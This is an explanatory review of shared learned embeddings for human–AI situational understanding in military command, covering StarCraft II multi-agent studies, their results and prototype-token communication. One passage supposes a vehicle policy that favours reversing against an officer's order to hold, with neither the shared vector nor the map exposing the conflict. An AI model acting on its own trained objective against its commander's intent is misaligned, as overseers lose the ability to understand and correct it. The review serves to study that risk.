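# Shared learned representations for human–AI situational understanding in command settings

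## What people and machines in a command post would have to share

In military or emergency command, a shared learned representation is a description of a situation that a computer has learned to produce from examples and that both autonomous machines and the people directing them can use. The machines run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. A neural network represents a situation as an *embedding* rather than as sentences or map symbols. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises what the network has taken from its inputs. The open question is whether a commander and staff could work from that same list, through a display, and add their own knowledge to it.

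Much of the interest comes from armies, which expect to field more drones and ground robots than a staff can follow individually. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) write about military coalitions, but they point out that quickly changing situations, scarce real training data, and noisy, incomplete inputs also occur across government and public services. A fire service directing drones over a burning district has much the same problem, although it faces no enemy.

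### A tank, a vehicle and an officer

Suppose an aerial drone detects a tank 1,200 metres away, on a bearing 30 degrees east of north. A friendly ground vehicle behind a ridge has no view of the tank but must move or take cover. An officer in a command post further back must decide whether to let the vehicle withdraw or order it to hold the road. The machine part of this example comes from *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute SRI and the US Army Research Laboratory that simulated battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

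The vehicle cannot use the drone's report directly, because the report gives the tank's position relative to the drone. Suppose the vehicle is exactly 1,000 metres east of the drone. The tank is 600 metres east and about 1,039 metres north of the drone, so it is 400 metres west and 1,039 metres north of the vehicle, at a range of roughly 1,114 metres. This calculation requires the two machines' relative positions. When an enemy jams satellite positioning, neither machine has that information, and the drone's report fits many possible positions of the tank. Engineers could write rules for such cases by hand. Sur and colleagues instead train networks to learn the conversion from simulated battles, arguing that learning requires no prior assumptions about sensor noise or enemy behaviour.

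An *encoder* is the network that turns an observation into an embedding. The drone's observation might be a few dozen measurements, such as the range, bearing, type and apparent condition of each unit in view. The encoder converts them into, say, (0.12, −0.87, 0.44), an invented example far shorter than a real embedding, and the drone transmits those numbers in place of its raw measurements. A *decoder* is a network that turns an embedding back into readable quantities, so that a screen in the command post can show a tank symbol at a grid reference. The *policy* is the part of an agent that maps what it knows to an action. On the ground vehicle, the policy takes the vehicle's own observation together with the drone's numbers and outputs "reverse" or "hold". In symbols:

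z = E(o)  ô = D(z)  a = π(o′, z)

Here o is the drone's observation, E is the encoder, z is the embedding, D is the decoder and ô is the reconstructed observation. For the vehicle, π is its policy, o′ is its own observation and a is its action. In the simplest form of training, a program adjusts E and D together to minimize the difference between o and ô over many examples.

That procedure doesn't give any single number its own meaning. The 0.12 need not stand for range or armour, and information about range may be spread across all three entries. Only networks trained together with the encoder can use the list. Sur and colleagues count this as a security benefit, since an enemy who intercepts the list cannot easily interpret it. The officer cannot interpret it without the decoder either, and an enemy who captured a working decoder would see the same map.

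### Awareness and understanding

The standard human-factors term for what the officer needs from that map is *situation awareness*. In the 1990s the American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. Noticing the tank symbol is perception, recognising that the tank covers the only bridge is comprehension, and expecting it to cross within ten minutes is projection.

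Military doctrine has a related term, *situational understanding*. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's basic manual on command and control, defines it as the product of applying analysis and judgement to relevant information to determine how the variables of an operation relate. The manual treats understanding as the highest of four levels. Data are unprocessed observations from any collector, human or mechanical. Processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. In the scene above, the drone's range reading is data and the tank symbol is information. The staff's estimate that the tank leads a larger attack is knowledge. The officer reaches understanding on grasping that holding the road would mean losing the vehicle and gaining nothing.

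Preece and Cerutti use an older definition that is more useful for testing a display because it specifies that a person should be able to draw conclusions about threats to the force or the mission, opportunities, and gaps in information. They also cite a 2010 British doctrine publication, in which awareness plus analysis gives comprehension, or insight, and comprehension plus judgement gives understanding, or foresight. Endsley includes projection in awareness, whereas the British scheme reserves foresight for understanding. A study that reports improved "situation awareness" may therefore have measured anything from spotting a symbol to predicting an attack, and readers have to check the test to find out which.

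A hypothetical case in the same paper shows why the distinction matters. Software monitoring a public market through CCTV flags a sudden burst of violent movement, then retrieves recent audio that contains rhythmic chanting. A person with local experience recognises a harmless dance ritual. Everything on the screen, including people's positions and movements, could have been correct and the alarm would still have been false. Preece and Cerutti allow that a machine with enough examples might learn to identify the dance, but they argue that the examples will often not exist and that somebody nearby may already know what it is.

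The gaps in information deserve as much attention as the threats. A decoder can output a position for the tank whether the drone detected it two seconds ago or lost it behind a wood twenty minutes ago. Sur and colleagues describe a picture in which each attribute has an uncertainty, such as a standard deviation, that shrinks as agents observe an area more often. If the display omits this uncertainty, the map looks complete and the officer can't tell which parts are guesses.

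### The common operational picture

Command posts keep much of this information on a *common operational picture*, or COP. The U.S. Army's dictionary, *Operational Terms*, gives two definitions. The joint definition, for all the American services, is a "single identical display of relevant information" that more than one command shares. The Army's own definition is a display "tailored to the user's requirements" and based on common data and information.

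The joint definition of a common operational picture requires every command to look at the same screen, while the Army's requires only that the underlying data be shared. Embeddings suit the Army definition better, because an artillery cell and a medical cell could run different decoders on one embedding and still have a common picture. However, two staffs with different screens could no longer check that they have the same facts simply by comparing what they see.

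Both definitions also rest on the phrase "relevant information". The U.S. Army manual on mission command defines this as information important to the commander and staff in exercising command. People decide what qualifies, using the manual's headings: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and support available, time available, and civil considerations. The content of an embedding is instead determined by training, which preserves whatever reduces the decoder's error or raises the agents' score and tends to discard the rest. Sur and colleagues simplify the COP to the current state of each friendly and enemy unit, meaning its position, health, weapon and similar attributes. This is sensible for a game, but on a real road it would leave out the school beside the bridge and the reason for holding the road.

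### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers use "shared representation" for at least three different arrangements, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

In the most literal form of sharing, the policy and the display draw on the same vector, an ordered list of numbers. Sur and colleagues have this in mind when they describe an embedding space that agents and human operators share. Because no separate reporting chain runs from the machine to the map, the officer's picture cannot fall behind the machine's information through somebody's failure to report. But the policy and the decoder that produces the map may use the vector differently. Suppose the embedding has just two numbers. The decoder computes the tank's position from the first, while the policy chooses between "reverse" and "hold" from the second, which happens to vary with the vehicle's remaining ammunition.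 The map is accurate, but an officer who studies it to learn why the vehicle is reversing will come away with the wrong reason.

Another approach standardises the messages between people and machines, so that none of them needs access to another's internal workings. Preece and Cerutti want humans, neural networks, and symbolic programs that work by explicit logic to master a "minimum set of common language" for a given task. This language must be able to express uncertainty, and it may include diagrams as well as words. Messages go in both directions. *Explainability* is the machine's capacity to give grounds for its output, and *tellability* is the capacity of people to give the machine knowledge that it will use.

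Engineers can work towards such a language for neural networks by *grounding*, which means training an embedding or message to correspond to observable quantities or human words. They can also restrict an agent's messages to a small set of learned vectors, or *prototype tokens*, whose meanings operators might learn. A smaller vocabulary is easier to learn but loses more information. If the available messages are "tank", "truck" and "unknown", the drone has to report an inflatable decoy as one of the three, and it can't pass on any oddity that its encoder registered in the decoy's heat signature.

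The loosest usage comes from work on *meaningful human control*, the principle that people should remain in control of autonomous systems and morally responsible for what those systems do. The idea arose in debates over autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn it into properties that engineers can design for. One of these is that humans and AI agents have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system they form and of its surroundings, including tasks, roles, desired outcomes, and what each party can and cannot do. The representations can differ in format, as an officer's mental model and the model in a vehicle's network do, provided they are compatible enough for the parties to cooperate and adapt.

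In their example of a failure, the driver of an automated car believes that the automation has control, while the automation operates as though the driver has it. This can happen even if neither is mistaken about the outside world. Designers must also decide how much each model should contain. A car approaching a pedestrian may need only the person's location and direction of travel, or it may also need an estimate of their age and intention. Designers of the ground vehicle face the same choice about its model of the officer. The vehicle may need only the order to hold, or it may also need some representation of the order's purpose.

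This property rests on two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and the second, *tracing*, requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, add a premise from the same debate that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without a clear grasp of the situation, does not exercise acceptable control. An officer who approves the vehicle's withdrawal only because the decoded map looks plausible comes close to doing the same.

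A system can achieve one of these arrangements without the others. If training rewarded the survival of friendly units, the vehicle's policy will favour reversing, while the officer may need the road held for ten more minutes. Even if they had an identical vector and an accurate common map, this conflict would not show up in either one. Two human officers share no vector, yet they often coordinate well because they trained in the same way and can guess each other's next move.

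### What command posts pass around now

Human staffs mostly rely on compatible models, which they check by having people explain their understanding aloud. Madison and colleagues' 2025 paper describes two routine procedures for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinate commanders restate the mission and their superior's intent, then set out their tasks and intended end state. In a back brief, they go through their detailed plans, including routes, timings, risks and the resources they still lack. Both briefs expose misunderstandings before anyone moves. As a warning, the paper cites the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, where American units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and an A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit. The account is too brief to separate the effect of the missing briefings from other causes.

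A decoded picture could serve as part of such a brief. It corresponds to the subordinate's account of the situation but includes nothing like the account of the plan. Sur and colleagues leave agents' intent to future work. Until somebody adds intent, the officer could learn where the vehicle's network places the tank and still not know what the vehicle is about to do.

The other information that circulates in a command post comes in formats that people designed. Madison and colleagues list intelligence reports, operations orders, decision support templates, execution matrices that assign tasks and times, and the COP itself. Most of these would count as explicit knowledge under the Army's manual on mission command, meaning knowledge that staffs can organise and transfer and that lends itself to precise meanings. The manual contrasts this with tacit knowledge, the experience and intuition in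 an individual's mind. A learned embedding fits neither class well, because software can copy and transmit it like any file but nobody can say what its entries mean.

Two American efforts to modernise this exchange are the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which aims to put command applications on a common base of data, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings sensor detections and other reports together on a map. Public descriptions of both refer to familiar forms of information, namely records of objects with a type, place and time, symbols on a map, and text. A neural network may well have generated the record, and almost any modern image detector uses embeddings internally, but the embedding stays inside the software and the staff officer receives a label and a location.

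The Army manuals and research papers discussed here describe no fielded system in which staff and autonomous agents work from one learned embedding. Madison and colleagues treat AI-enabled command as a future development and call their proposed commander's interfaces notional. The lack of a described system is weak evidence that none exists, because doctrine covers products and procedures and seldom software internals. Still, anyone who claims operational experience with shared embeddings should have to provide evidence of it.

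Interest in shared representations may grow as command posts change. *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (Stenson, 2026), a short Army video, introduces a new doctrine note on employing "command and control nodes". In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) expect such nodes to be dispersed, mobile and at times cut off from one another. Poor links favour compact messages, which is an argument for embeddings. They also make it harder to gather people for a briefing, so a staff would have fewer chances to discover that it had misread the situation.

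### Four questions for any candidate

To check whether the information in a representation is correct, a researcher needs the *ground truth*, the actual state of the world, which is available in a simulator but not on a battlefield. Comparing the decoded picture with the ground truth can reveal errors of position and *hallucinations*, which in this literature are units shown as alive when they are dead. A good score in simulation may not hold for *out-of-distribution* situations, those unlike the training data, and an enemy who uses decoys has a strong incentive to create them.

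*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a display shows the information that the agent's decision depends on. The display of the two-number embedding above was correct but had poor faithfulness. Preece and Cerutti make a similar demand of explanations. They tie the lowest layer of an explanation to the model's internal states, so that the explanation is more than a rationalisation after the event. A direct test of faithfulness is to change only the tank's position in the embedding and see whether the vehicle's choice changes.

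Only tests on people can show whether operators read the picture correctly. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that teams can observe the same data and reach incompatible conclusions. Sur and colleagues call their picture interpretable, but the word describes the format of the output, which is positions and health values instead of raw vectors. They discuss how operators might use the picture but restrict the study to autonomous agents, so it doesn't show whether an officer under time pressure would draw the right conclusion.

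Operators may need to add information to the shared representation that no sensor has picked up, such as a villager's warning that the road beyond the bridge is mined. In the design of Sur and colleagues, a person could in principle encode such a report and send it to the agents through the agents' own network. The encoder would need some way to represent a mine, and the policies would need to have learned to respond to one. Someone also has to judge whether the villager is right. Madison and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future staffs might include "human deception checkers" to validate what goes into the common picture. They listed as unsolved how a learning system should treat conflicting input from several people, and how it should pass on a critical report that only one or two of them have made.

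## Training one embedding for the agents' decisions and the operator's map

Training agents to win doesn't ensure that their embedding keeps the facts an operator's map needs. Researchers usually train such agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program runs a simulation many times, scores each outcome with a reward, and adjusts the networks to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. When the agents can also exchange numbers, the same process shapes their messages. It favours any messages that raise the reward, even if a person couldn't turn them into a map. The StarCraft work therefore adds a second training task, which is to reconstruct the battlefield correctly from the same numbers.

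### Grounding messages in observations, then in the state

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* that a simple version of this second task helps the agents themselves. Without a common code, sending a message brings no reward until the receiver responds correctly, and the receiver cannot learn a response until the messages follow some pattern. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem with an *autoencoder*, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce the encoder's input. Each agent learned to compress its view into a short message from which its own decoder could recover that view, and broadcast the message to the others. Reinforcement learning only had to teach the receivers how to act.

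In one of the three test games, two agents move around a small grid, each seeing a patch of nine squares, and earn a reward of 1 if they open a red door before a blue one. Agents with autoencoded messages averaged 0.98, compared with 0.17 for agents that learned their messages by reinforcement learning and 0.12 for agents with no channel. In a harder game, each agent had to tell the other which of ten kinds of photograph it saw, and the averages were 0.35 and 0.10. When Lin and colleagues let reinforcement learning adjust the autoencoded messages as well, performance fell in two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suspect that the rewards for messages had too little to do with what the agents saw, which pulled the networks in conflicting directions.

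Autoencoded observations are still a poor basis for a common map. Sur and colleagues point out that a decoded message, like the drone's raw report, gives positions relative to its sender. They also consider a chain of agents in which each can reach only its neighbour. Every agent must forward what it receives, as well as report what it sees, for the first agent's sighting to reach the last. In a branching network, the number of messages can grow exponentially. In their solution, each agent merges everything it has seen and received into one estimate of the *state*, the simulator's full record of every unit, and transmits a compressed version of that estimate.

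The evidence for grounding messages in the state comes from *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023), a short precursor to the SRI and Army study with two of the same authors. Yu, Lee and colleagues first trained QMIX, a standard algorithm for training teams that do not communicate, on one set of starting positions and tested it on others. On a map where a team must find and destroy a single enemy, QMIX won 38% and 28% of battles in the two hardest new layouts. When every agent could read the true state from the simulator, those figures rose to 56% and 60%. Extending each unit's sight range from 5 to 30 also raised QMIX's win rate on the training layout from 39% to 99%.

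The appendix to the same paper reports a counterexample on a map where a small team must alternately retreat and strike. Access to the true state lowered QMIX's win rate there in all three new layouts, from 63% to 16% in the worst case. Knowing the state seems to help most when the main difficulty is finding the enemy. On maps that depend more on timing and movement, the extra inputs may give the network more chances to memorise features of the training layout.

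### What each agent computes

In the system of Sur and colleagues, every agent runs a copy of the same networks. One time step goes as follows:

z = E(o, a)  zₛ = A(z₁ … z_N, zₛ₁ … zₛ_N)  hₛ = G(zₛ)  ŝ = D(hₛ)

The encoder E turns the agent's observation o and its last action a into z, a list of numbers between −1 and 1. For the drone in the earlier example, z summarises the tank sighting and the drone's most recent move. Each agent transmits z together with zₛ, a second list that summarises its estimate of the whole battlefield, including its predictions about units it can't see. The study sets the communication dimension at 32, but its definitions don't make clear whether 32 is the length of each list or of the two combined.

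The receiving agent merges the incoming lists by *cross-attention* (marked A). It scores each pairing of the agents' observations with their battlefield summaries, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the summaries by those weights, so higher-scoring summaries count for more. A jammed message arrives as a list of zeros, and its sender gets no notice of the failure. The agents repeat the exchange to bring their estimates closer together, three times per step in the main design.

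G is a *recurrent network*, which keeps a memory and updates it at each step. This memory, hₛ, consists of 64 numbers and can retain information about the tank after the drone loses sight of it. If reconnaissance has established where everyone started, the system can load those positions into the memory at the outset. Yu and colleagues' earlier version requires this information. Its agents always know the initial state and track changes from there, which is an optimistic assumption when facing an enemy.

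The decoder D turns the 64 numbers into a position, health, shield, weapon status and type for each unit. It centres the map on the agent that runs it, in this case the vehicle. Yu and colleagues assemble their map slightly differently, using the decoded observation inside the agent's visual range and the decoded state estimate beyond it.

The policy combines the same 64 numbers with a second memory of its own to estimate how much reward each available action would eventually bring. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the decoder never receives the second memory, this arrangement only approximates the literal form of sharing described earlier.

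Two restrictions matter for use outside the game. First, the networks have a fixed number of slots for units, filled with zeros when a unit is dead or out of view, and Sur and colleagues list a variable number of agents as an unsolved problem. Second, the agents' observations don't include terrain, so a vehicle trained this way has no direct input for a ridge or a bridge, and the decoded map has no output for them.

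### The joint training objective

Training adjusts all of these networks together to make one sum as small as possible. In simplified notation, the sum is:

[Q − (r + Q′)]² + ‖s − ŝ‖ + ‖o − ô‖ + ‖a − â‖ + λ(1 − H)(H − Ĥ)²

The first term is the decision error. Q is the total reward the team expects from its present actions, r is the reward it receives at this step, and Q′ is the total it expects from the next step on. If the team expects 10, receives 1 and then expects 8, its first estimate was too high by 1, because 1 + 8 is 9. QMIX computes the team's Q by combining the agents' individual estimates with weights that depend on the true state. Reducing the decision error teaches the agents which actions lead to more reward.

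The picture error, ‖s − ŝ‖, is the distance between the decoded map and the true state, averaged over the agents. The next two terms form the observation error, which is the reconstruction loss from Lin and colleagues' autoencoder, applied to each agent's own view and last action. This loss trains z to retain what the sender saw.

The last term penalises hallucination. H is a unit's true health, Ĥ is the decoder's estimate of it, and λ, normally 3, sets the strength of the penalty. For a dead unit, H is 0 and the penalty applies in full. For a unit in perfect health, 1 − H is 0 and there is no penalty, even if the map shows the unit as dead. Suppose an enemy tank is equally likely to be destroyed or undamaged. A decoder that minimises squared error alone would report a health of 0.5, but the extra penalty lowers the best estimate to 0.2. The map then shows fewer destroyed units as alive but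 understates live enemies, and an officer deciding whether to hold a road might prefer the opposite bias.

The decoder learns from ground truth supplied by the simulator. At every training step, the program compares the decoded map with the real position and health of every unit, including units that no agent can see. QMIX also uses the true state to set its mixing weights. The agents don't need the true state after training, but training or retraining this decoder on a real battlefield would require some substitute for it. Lin and colleagues' autoencoder needs only the agent's own view, so it could in principle keep learning in the field.

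The sum has no weights other than λ to balance winning against map accuracy, and the two can conflict. In the scenario that calls for retreat, the map's error rose during training while the policy improved, which Sur and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between the two. In the other two scenarios, where winning requires locating the enemy, the error fell steadily.

### Three simulated battles

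In Air-Ground Recon, one flying scout and ten ground units face a single enemy. All ten ground units must attack to destroy it, and must do so before a timer expires, so the scout has to communicate the enemy's location. In Withdrawing Attack (3S-vs-5Z in the game's shorthand), three fast units fight five slower ones. The fast units survive by striking, pulling back and spreading the damage among themselves.

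TigerClaw is the most military of the three. Officers and instructors at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Moore, Georgia, developed the scenario. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it in StarCraft II in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. They shaped the game's largest available map to resemble a real desert area cut by a wadi, a dry riverbed that vehicles can cross at only a few points. They replaced the science-fiction graphics with standard military symbols and scaled weapon ranges from published data. They chose estimated damage and health values that keep the fight challenging for both sides, and they usually gave each unit one weapon, although a real company would have several. Goecks and colleagues trained a single artificial commander for the whole blue force. Sur and colleagues instead give each of five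 blue units its own copy of the policy, and the blue side wins by destroying 80% of a red force that follows fixed rules.

TigerClaw is a weak test of whether communication helps. QMIX, which sends no messages, wins 88% of battles under training conditions, while the joint method wins 90% or 91%, depending on the table. In Air-Ground Recon, under the same conditions, QMIX wins 47% and the joint method wins 99%.

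### Win rates under degraded conditions

Sur and colleagues therefore concentrate on what happens when conditions worsen after training. They compare their method with plain QMIX, QMIX given the initial state, and QMIX whose agents receive one another's raw observations. They also compare it with earlier systems that learn to communicate, including TarMAC, which uses attention to weight the messages an agent receives.

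Cutting the sight range in TigerClaw from 30 pixels to 20 and then 10 lowered the joint method's win rate from 0.90 to 0.81 and then 0.64. The version using raw observations fell from 0.88 to 0.74 and then 0.65, so the learned estimate had an advantage at moderate loss of sight but not at severe loss. Both did much better than plain QMIX, which had a win rate of 0.43 at 10 pixels. In Withdrawing Attack, cutting the range from 9 pixels to 6 left the joint method at 0.94, plain QMIX at 0.79 and the raw-observation version at 0.11. At 3 pixels, none of them won a battle. In Air-Ground Recon, QMIX with the initial state kept a win rate of 0.98 at the shortest range and the joint method 0.92, so the study's claim that the joint method is the most robust in all three scenarios is too strong.

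Reducing sight range may also be a weaker test of missing information than it appears. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the range from 9 to 3 in a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark with random teams and starting positions. The win rate of a standard algorithm fell by only 0.03, because the units' local observations still contained enough information to fight with. Some of the steep drops that Sur and colleagues measured could therefore come more from testing policies at a sight range they had never trained on than from the lost information.

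Changed starting positions gave more mixed results. The table gives the win rates on the training layout and the new layouts of each scenario.

| Layout | Joint method | QMIX, no messages | QMIX with initial state | QMIX with raw observations | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing Attack, training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Withdrawing Attack, new 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
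| Withdrawing Attack, new 2 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Withdrawing Attack, new 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Air-Ground Recon, training | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Air-Ground Recon, new 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Air-Ground Recon, new 2 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Air-Ground Recon, new 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| TigerClaw, training | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
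| TigerClaw, new 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TigerClaw, new 2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The joint method scores highest on both new TigerClaw layouts. In Withdrawing Attack, it scores below plain QMIX on all three new layouts and far below TarMAC on the second. Sur and colleagues report an average of 0.837 for their method against 0.645 for TarMAC, the next best among systems that learn to communicate. Those averages include the training layouts and leave out the stronger baselines. Across the eight new layouts alone, the joint method averages 0.79, raw observations 0.75, the initial state 0.73 and TarMAC 0.59. The joint method's lead of 0.04 over sending raw observations is modest. Each figure averages 5,000 battles, but the table gives no spread across repeated trainings, so a reader cannot tell how much of that lead is due to chance.

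Yu and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern. They claim higher win rates in eight of nine new layouts, but their appendix supports this for only five when all baselines are included. On one Withdrawing Attack layout, their method won 13% of battles, while plain QMIX won 63%.

State prediction alone doesn't explain the successes either. MASIA, an earlier system included in both comparisons, also trains its agents' messages to reconstruct the global state. It won almost no Withdrawing Attack battles, even on the training layout, where agents without messages won nearly all of theirs. Its training evidently failed on that map, perhaps for reasons unrelated to grounding, so the result is weak evidence about grounding itself.

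With three message rounds per step instead of one, the win rate in Air-Ground Recon rose from 0.33 to 0.97, while TigerClaw went from 0.85 to 0.87 and Withdrawing Attack fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Extra rounds take time and add radio traffic, so a force would want them only for tasks that depend on relaying a location.

To simulate GPS denial, Sur and colleagues set the agents' coordinates to zero. In TigerClaw, the win rate fell from 0.87 to 0.85 when only the helicopter and scouts kept their GPS, and to 0.73 when no unit did. In Withdrawing Attack, it fell from 0.93 to 0.83 when one unit kept its GPS, and to 0.70 when none did. Keeping GPS on some units therefore helped the team in these two scenarios. In Air-Ground Recon, the rate was 0.68 whether or not the flying scout kept its GPS. Policies trained without GPS from the start reached 0.94 in Air-Ground Recon and 0.88 in TigerClaw, which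 suggests that much of the loss occurred because the original policies had not trained under GPS denial, and that such training could reverse it. Sur and colleagues did not compare other methods in this test.

### How little the policy needs

To find out how much information the messages have to carry, Yu and colleagues shortened them from 32 numbers to 16, 8 and 4 on the Air-Ground Recon map. Win rates barely fell:

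| Numbers per message | Training layout | New layout 1 | New layout 2 | New layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.1% | 96.7% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 96.2% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 62.3% | 63.3% |

The largest loss from shortening the messages from 32 to 4 is under eight percentage points, and on the training layout the shortest messages did best. The task helps explain this, because the team mainly needs one enemy's location, which takes two coordinates, and a single real number can hold several digits of information. A battle with thirty enemy vehicles would be a much harder test.

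In another experiment, Yu and colleagues blocked every message during testing. Performance fell by about 20% in one Withdrawing Attack layout, where the enemy moves. On the other maps, communication did no harm and sometimes helped, but the enemy is mostly stationary, and they acknowledge that the known initial state supplies most of the information. The message-size test used one of those maps. Messages of four numbers may have been enough there because the agents already knew where the enemy was. If so, the test is weak evidence of how far a system can compress information about a moving enemy.

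In the comparison of one and three message rounds, the extra rounds mattered most in Air-Ground Recon, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the later system treats the initial state as optional, and its agents probably had to learn the enemy's starting position from the scout, since a win rate of 0.33 with a single round would be hard to explain if they had already known it. If so, messages matter when they give the agents new information.

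A commander can't infer from a high win rate that the operator's map is complete. A policy that needs only one enemy's location to win could win just as often with an embedding that had lost the health and type of every other unit, but the map would be nearly empty. Only the picture error in the training objective penalizes the loss of those details. Yu and colleagues report win rates and returns for the shortened messages but no map error for each length, so their test doesn't show whether four numbers would still support a usable display. An engineer who compressed messages until the win rate began to fall might make the map unusable well before that point. Sur and colleagues do not vary message length and leave bandwidth to future work.

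### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems also reconstruct the state, but change the method. *M2I2* (2025) trains a decoder to recover the global state from an agent's merged messages, much as in the StarCraft work, and adds a network that infers which actions took the team from one state to the next. This second task encourages the embedding to keep information about what units are doing as well as where they are. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) first predicts what each agent will observe next, then combines those local predictions into a global state. The stated reason is that local changes are easier to learn.

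Hidden enemies are a problem for any decoder that must output a single estimate. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), which predicts future game states as text, notes that the current observation doesn't fully determine what unseen enemies will do, although a record of past observations improves the predictions. Yang and colleagues argue that networks trained to output one best estimate either average the possibilities or pick one arbitrarily. If a tank is equally likely to be at a northern or a southern crossing ten kilometres apart, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them, in a stretch of wadi that no tank can enter. Their system instead uses *diffusion*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible state remains. Some runs can place the tank at the northern crossing and others at the southern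 one. A staff might find maps of both possibilities more useful than a single map showing an impossible position, although the system's own agents act on only one sample.

Most of these decoders still need the true state during training. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) gives each agent a separate model that learns from the agent's own observations and actions and the messages it receives. The model predicts the agent's next observation and reward, both of which real equipment could record. But predicting what one agent will see does not yet produce a map of the whole battle.

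*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor in its choice of tests, which include the Air-Ground Recon map. A large language model writes the message rules as code before the agents train. A decoder then checks which parts of the state each agent can recover, and the language model revises the rules twice. In the first draft, the flying scout sends the enemy's position relative to itself. The ground units can't use this without knowing where the scout is, so the first revision adds clues to the scout's position. The second adds a fixed reference point and labels for the units in view. The average win rate on the StarCraft maps rose from 68.5% with the first draft to 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second.

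Agents in this system still compress the messages into an embedding for their policies, but they also learn to predict which parts of their own reconstruction are reliable. Removing that prediction task lowered performance by about six percentage points. On the benchmark with random teams and starting positions, the method won 68%, 58% and 42% of battles in three scenarios, slightly more than agents that had the full true state, though the differences are within the variation between training runs. Bae and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Sur and colleagues, but their results show that messages with explicit contents, such as an offset, a reference point and a unit's label, need not reduce the agents' performance on these tasks.

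## Training agents to use tokens, concepts or words that people can learn

A map decoder does not make the agents' own messages readable. Engineers can instead restrict the embedding during training to a few tokens that people can learn, to named concepts, or to words. The measured performance losses were mostly small, and some teams improved, even though these restrictions give agents less freedom than a list of arbitrary numbers does. However, the tasks were much simpler than the StarCraft battles.

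### Prototype tokens

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained teams whose members could send only prototype tokens, which are vectors from a limited set. At each step, a *prototype network* takes the output of the agent's recurrent network and selects one of these vectors to send. Each receiver averages the vectors it receives and feeds the average into its own recurrent network, which produces the action.

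Suppose that each message is a pair of numbers and the only allowed tokens are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.7, −0.6). A scout whose network computes (0.84, 0.17) has to send one of these three tokens instead. Nobody assigns the tokens a meaning. Reinforcement learning adjusts both the tokens' vectors and the choice among them, according to what helps the team.

The usual alternative is a *one-hot code*, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the message. All one-hot codes are equally far apart, so the receiver learns nothing from the distance between them. Prototype tokens can lie close together or far apart. A neural network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, so it can learn more easily if neighbouring tokens call for similar actions. When the task is to reach a location, neighbouring tokens should therefore stand for neighbouring places.

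Noise probably strengthens this effect. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021), which introduced the method, reports meaningful arrangements of tokens when the environment was noisy and some wrong answers earned more reward than others. Agents then lose less reward from a garbled message if neighboring tokens mean nearly the same thing.

Karten and colleagues looked for this pattern in a game on a 9-by-9 grid, in which a "lost child" sends its location to a searching "parent". The agents settled on nine tokens for the 81 squares, each covering a distinct patch of the grid. The distance between two tokens explained about half of the variation in the distance between the places they referred to (r² of about 0.5), compared with none for one-hot codes (r² of 0). A person who has learned two of the prototype tokens can therefore make a reasonable guess about a third between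 them, though the guess will sometimes be wrong. Teams that included a person did somewhat better with prototypes than with one-hot codes.

The tokens were harder to interpret in a second game, in which up to ten cars that cannot see one another cross a junction. One token often covered several locations, and a car sent the same token whether it was about to brake or accelerate. Cars announced themselves on entering the junction and then sent informative tokens only at key points. At least 30% of messages could be blocked without harm because the other cars remembered earlier ones. An officer who opened the display halfway through would have missed important earlier messages.

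The next table compares agent-only teams that sent unrestricted vectors with teams that sent prototypes. The last row adds a limit on how often agents may transmit.

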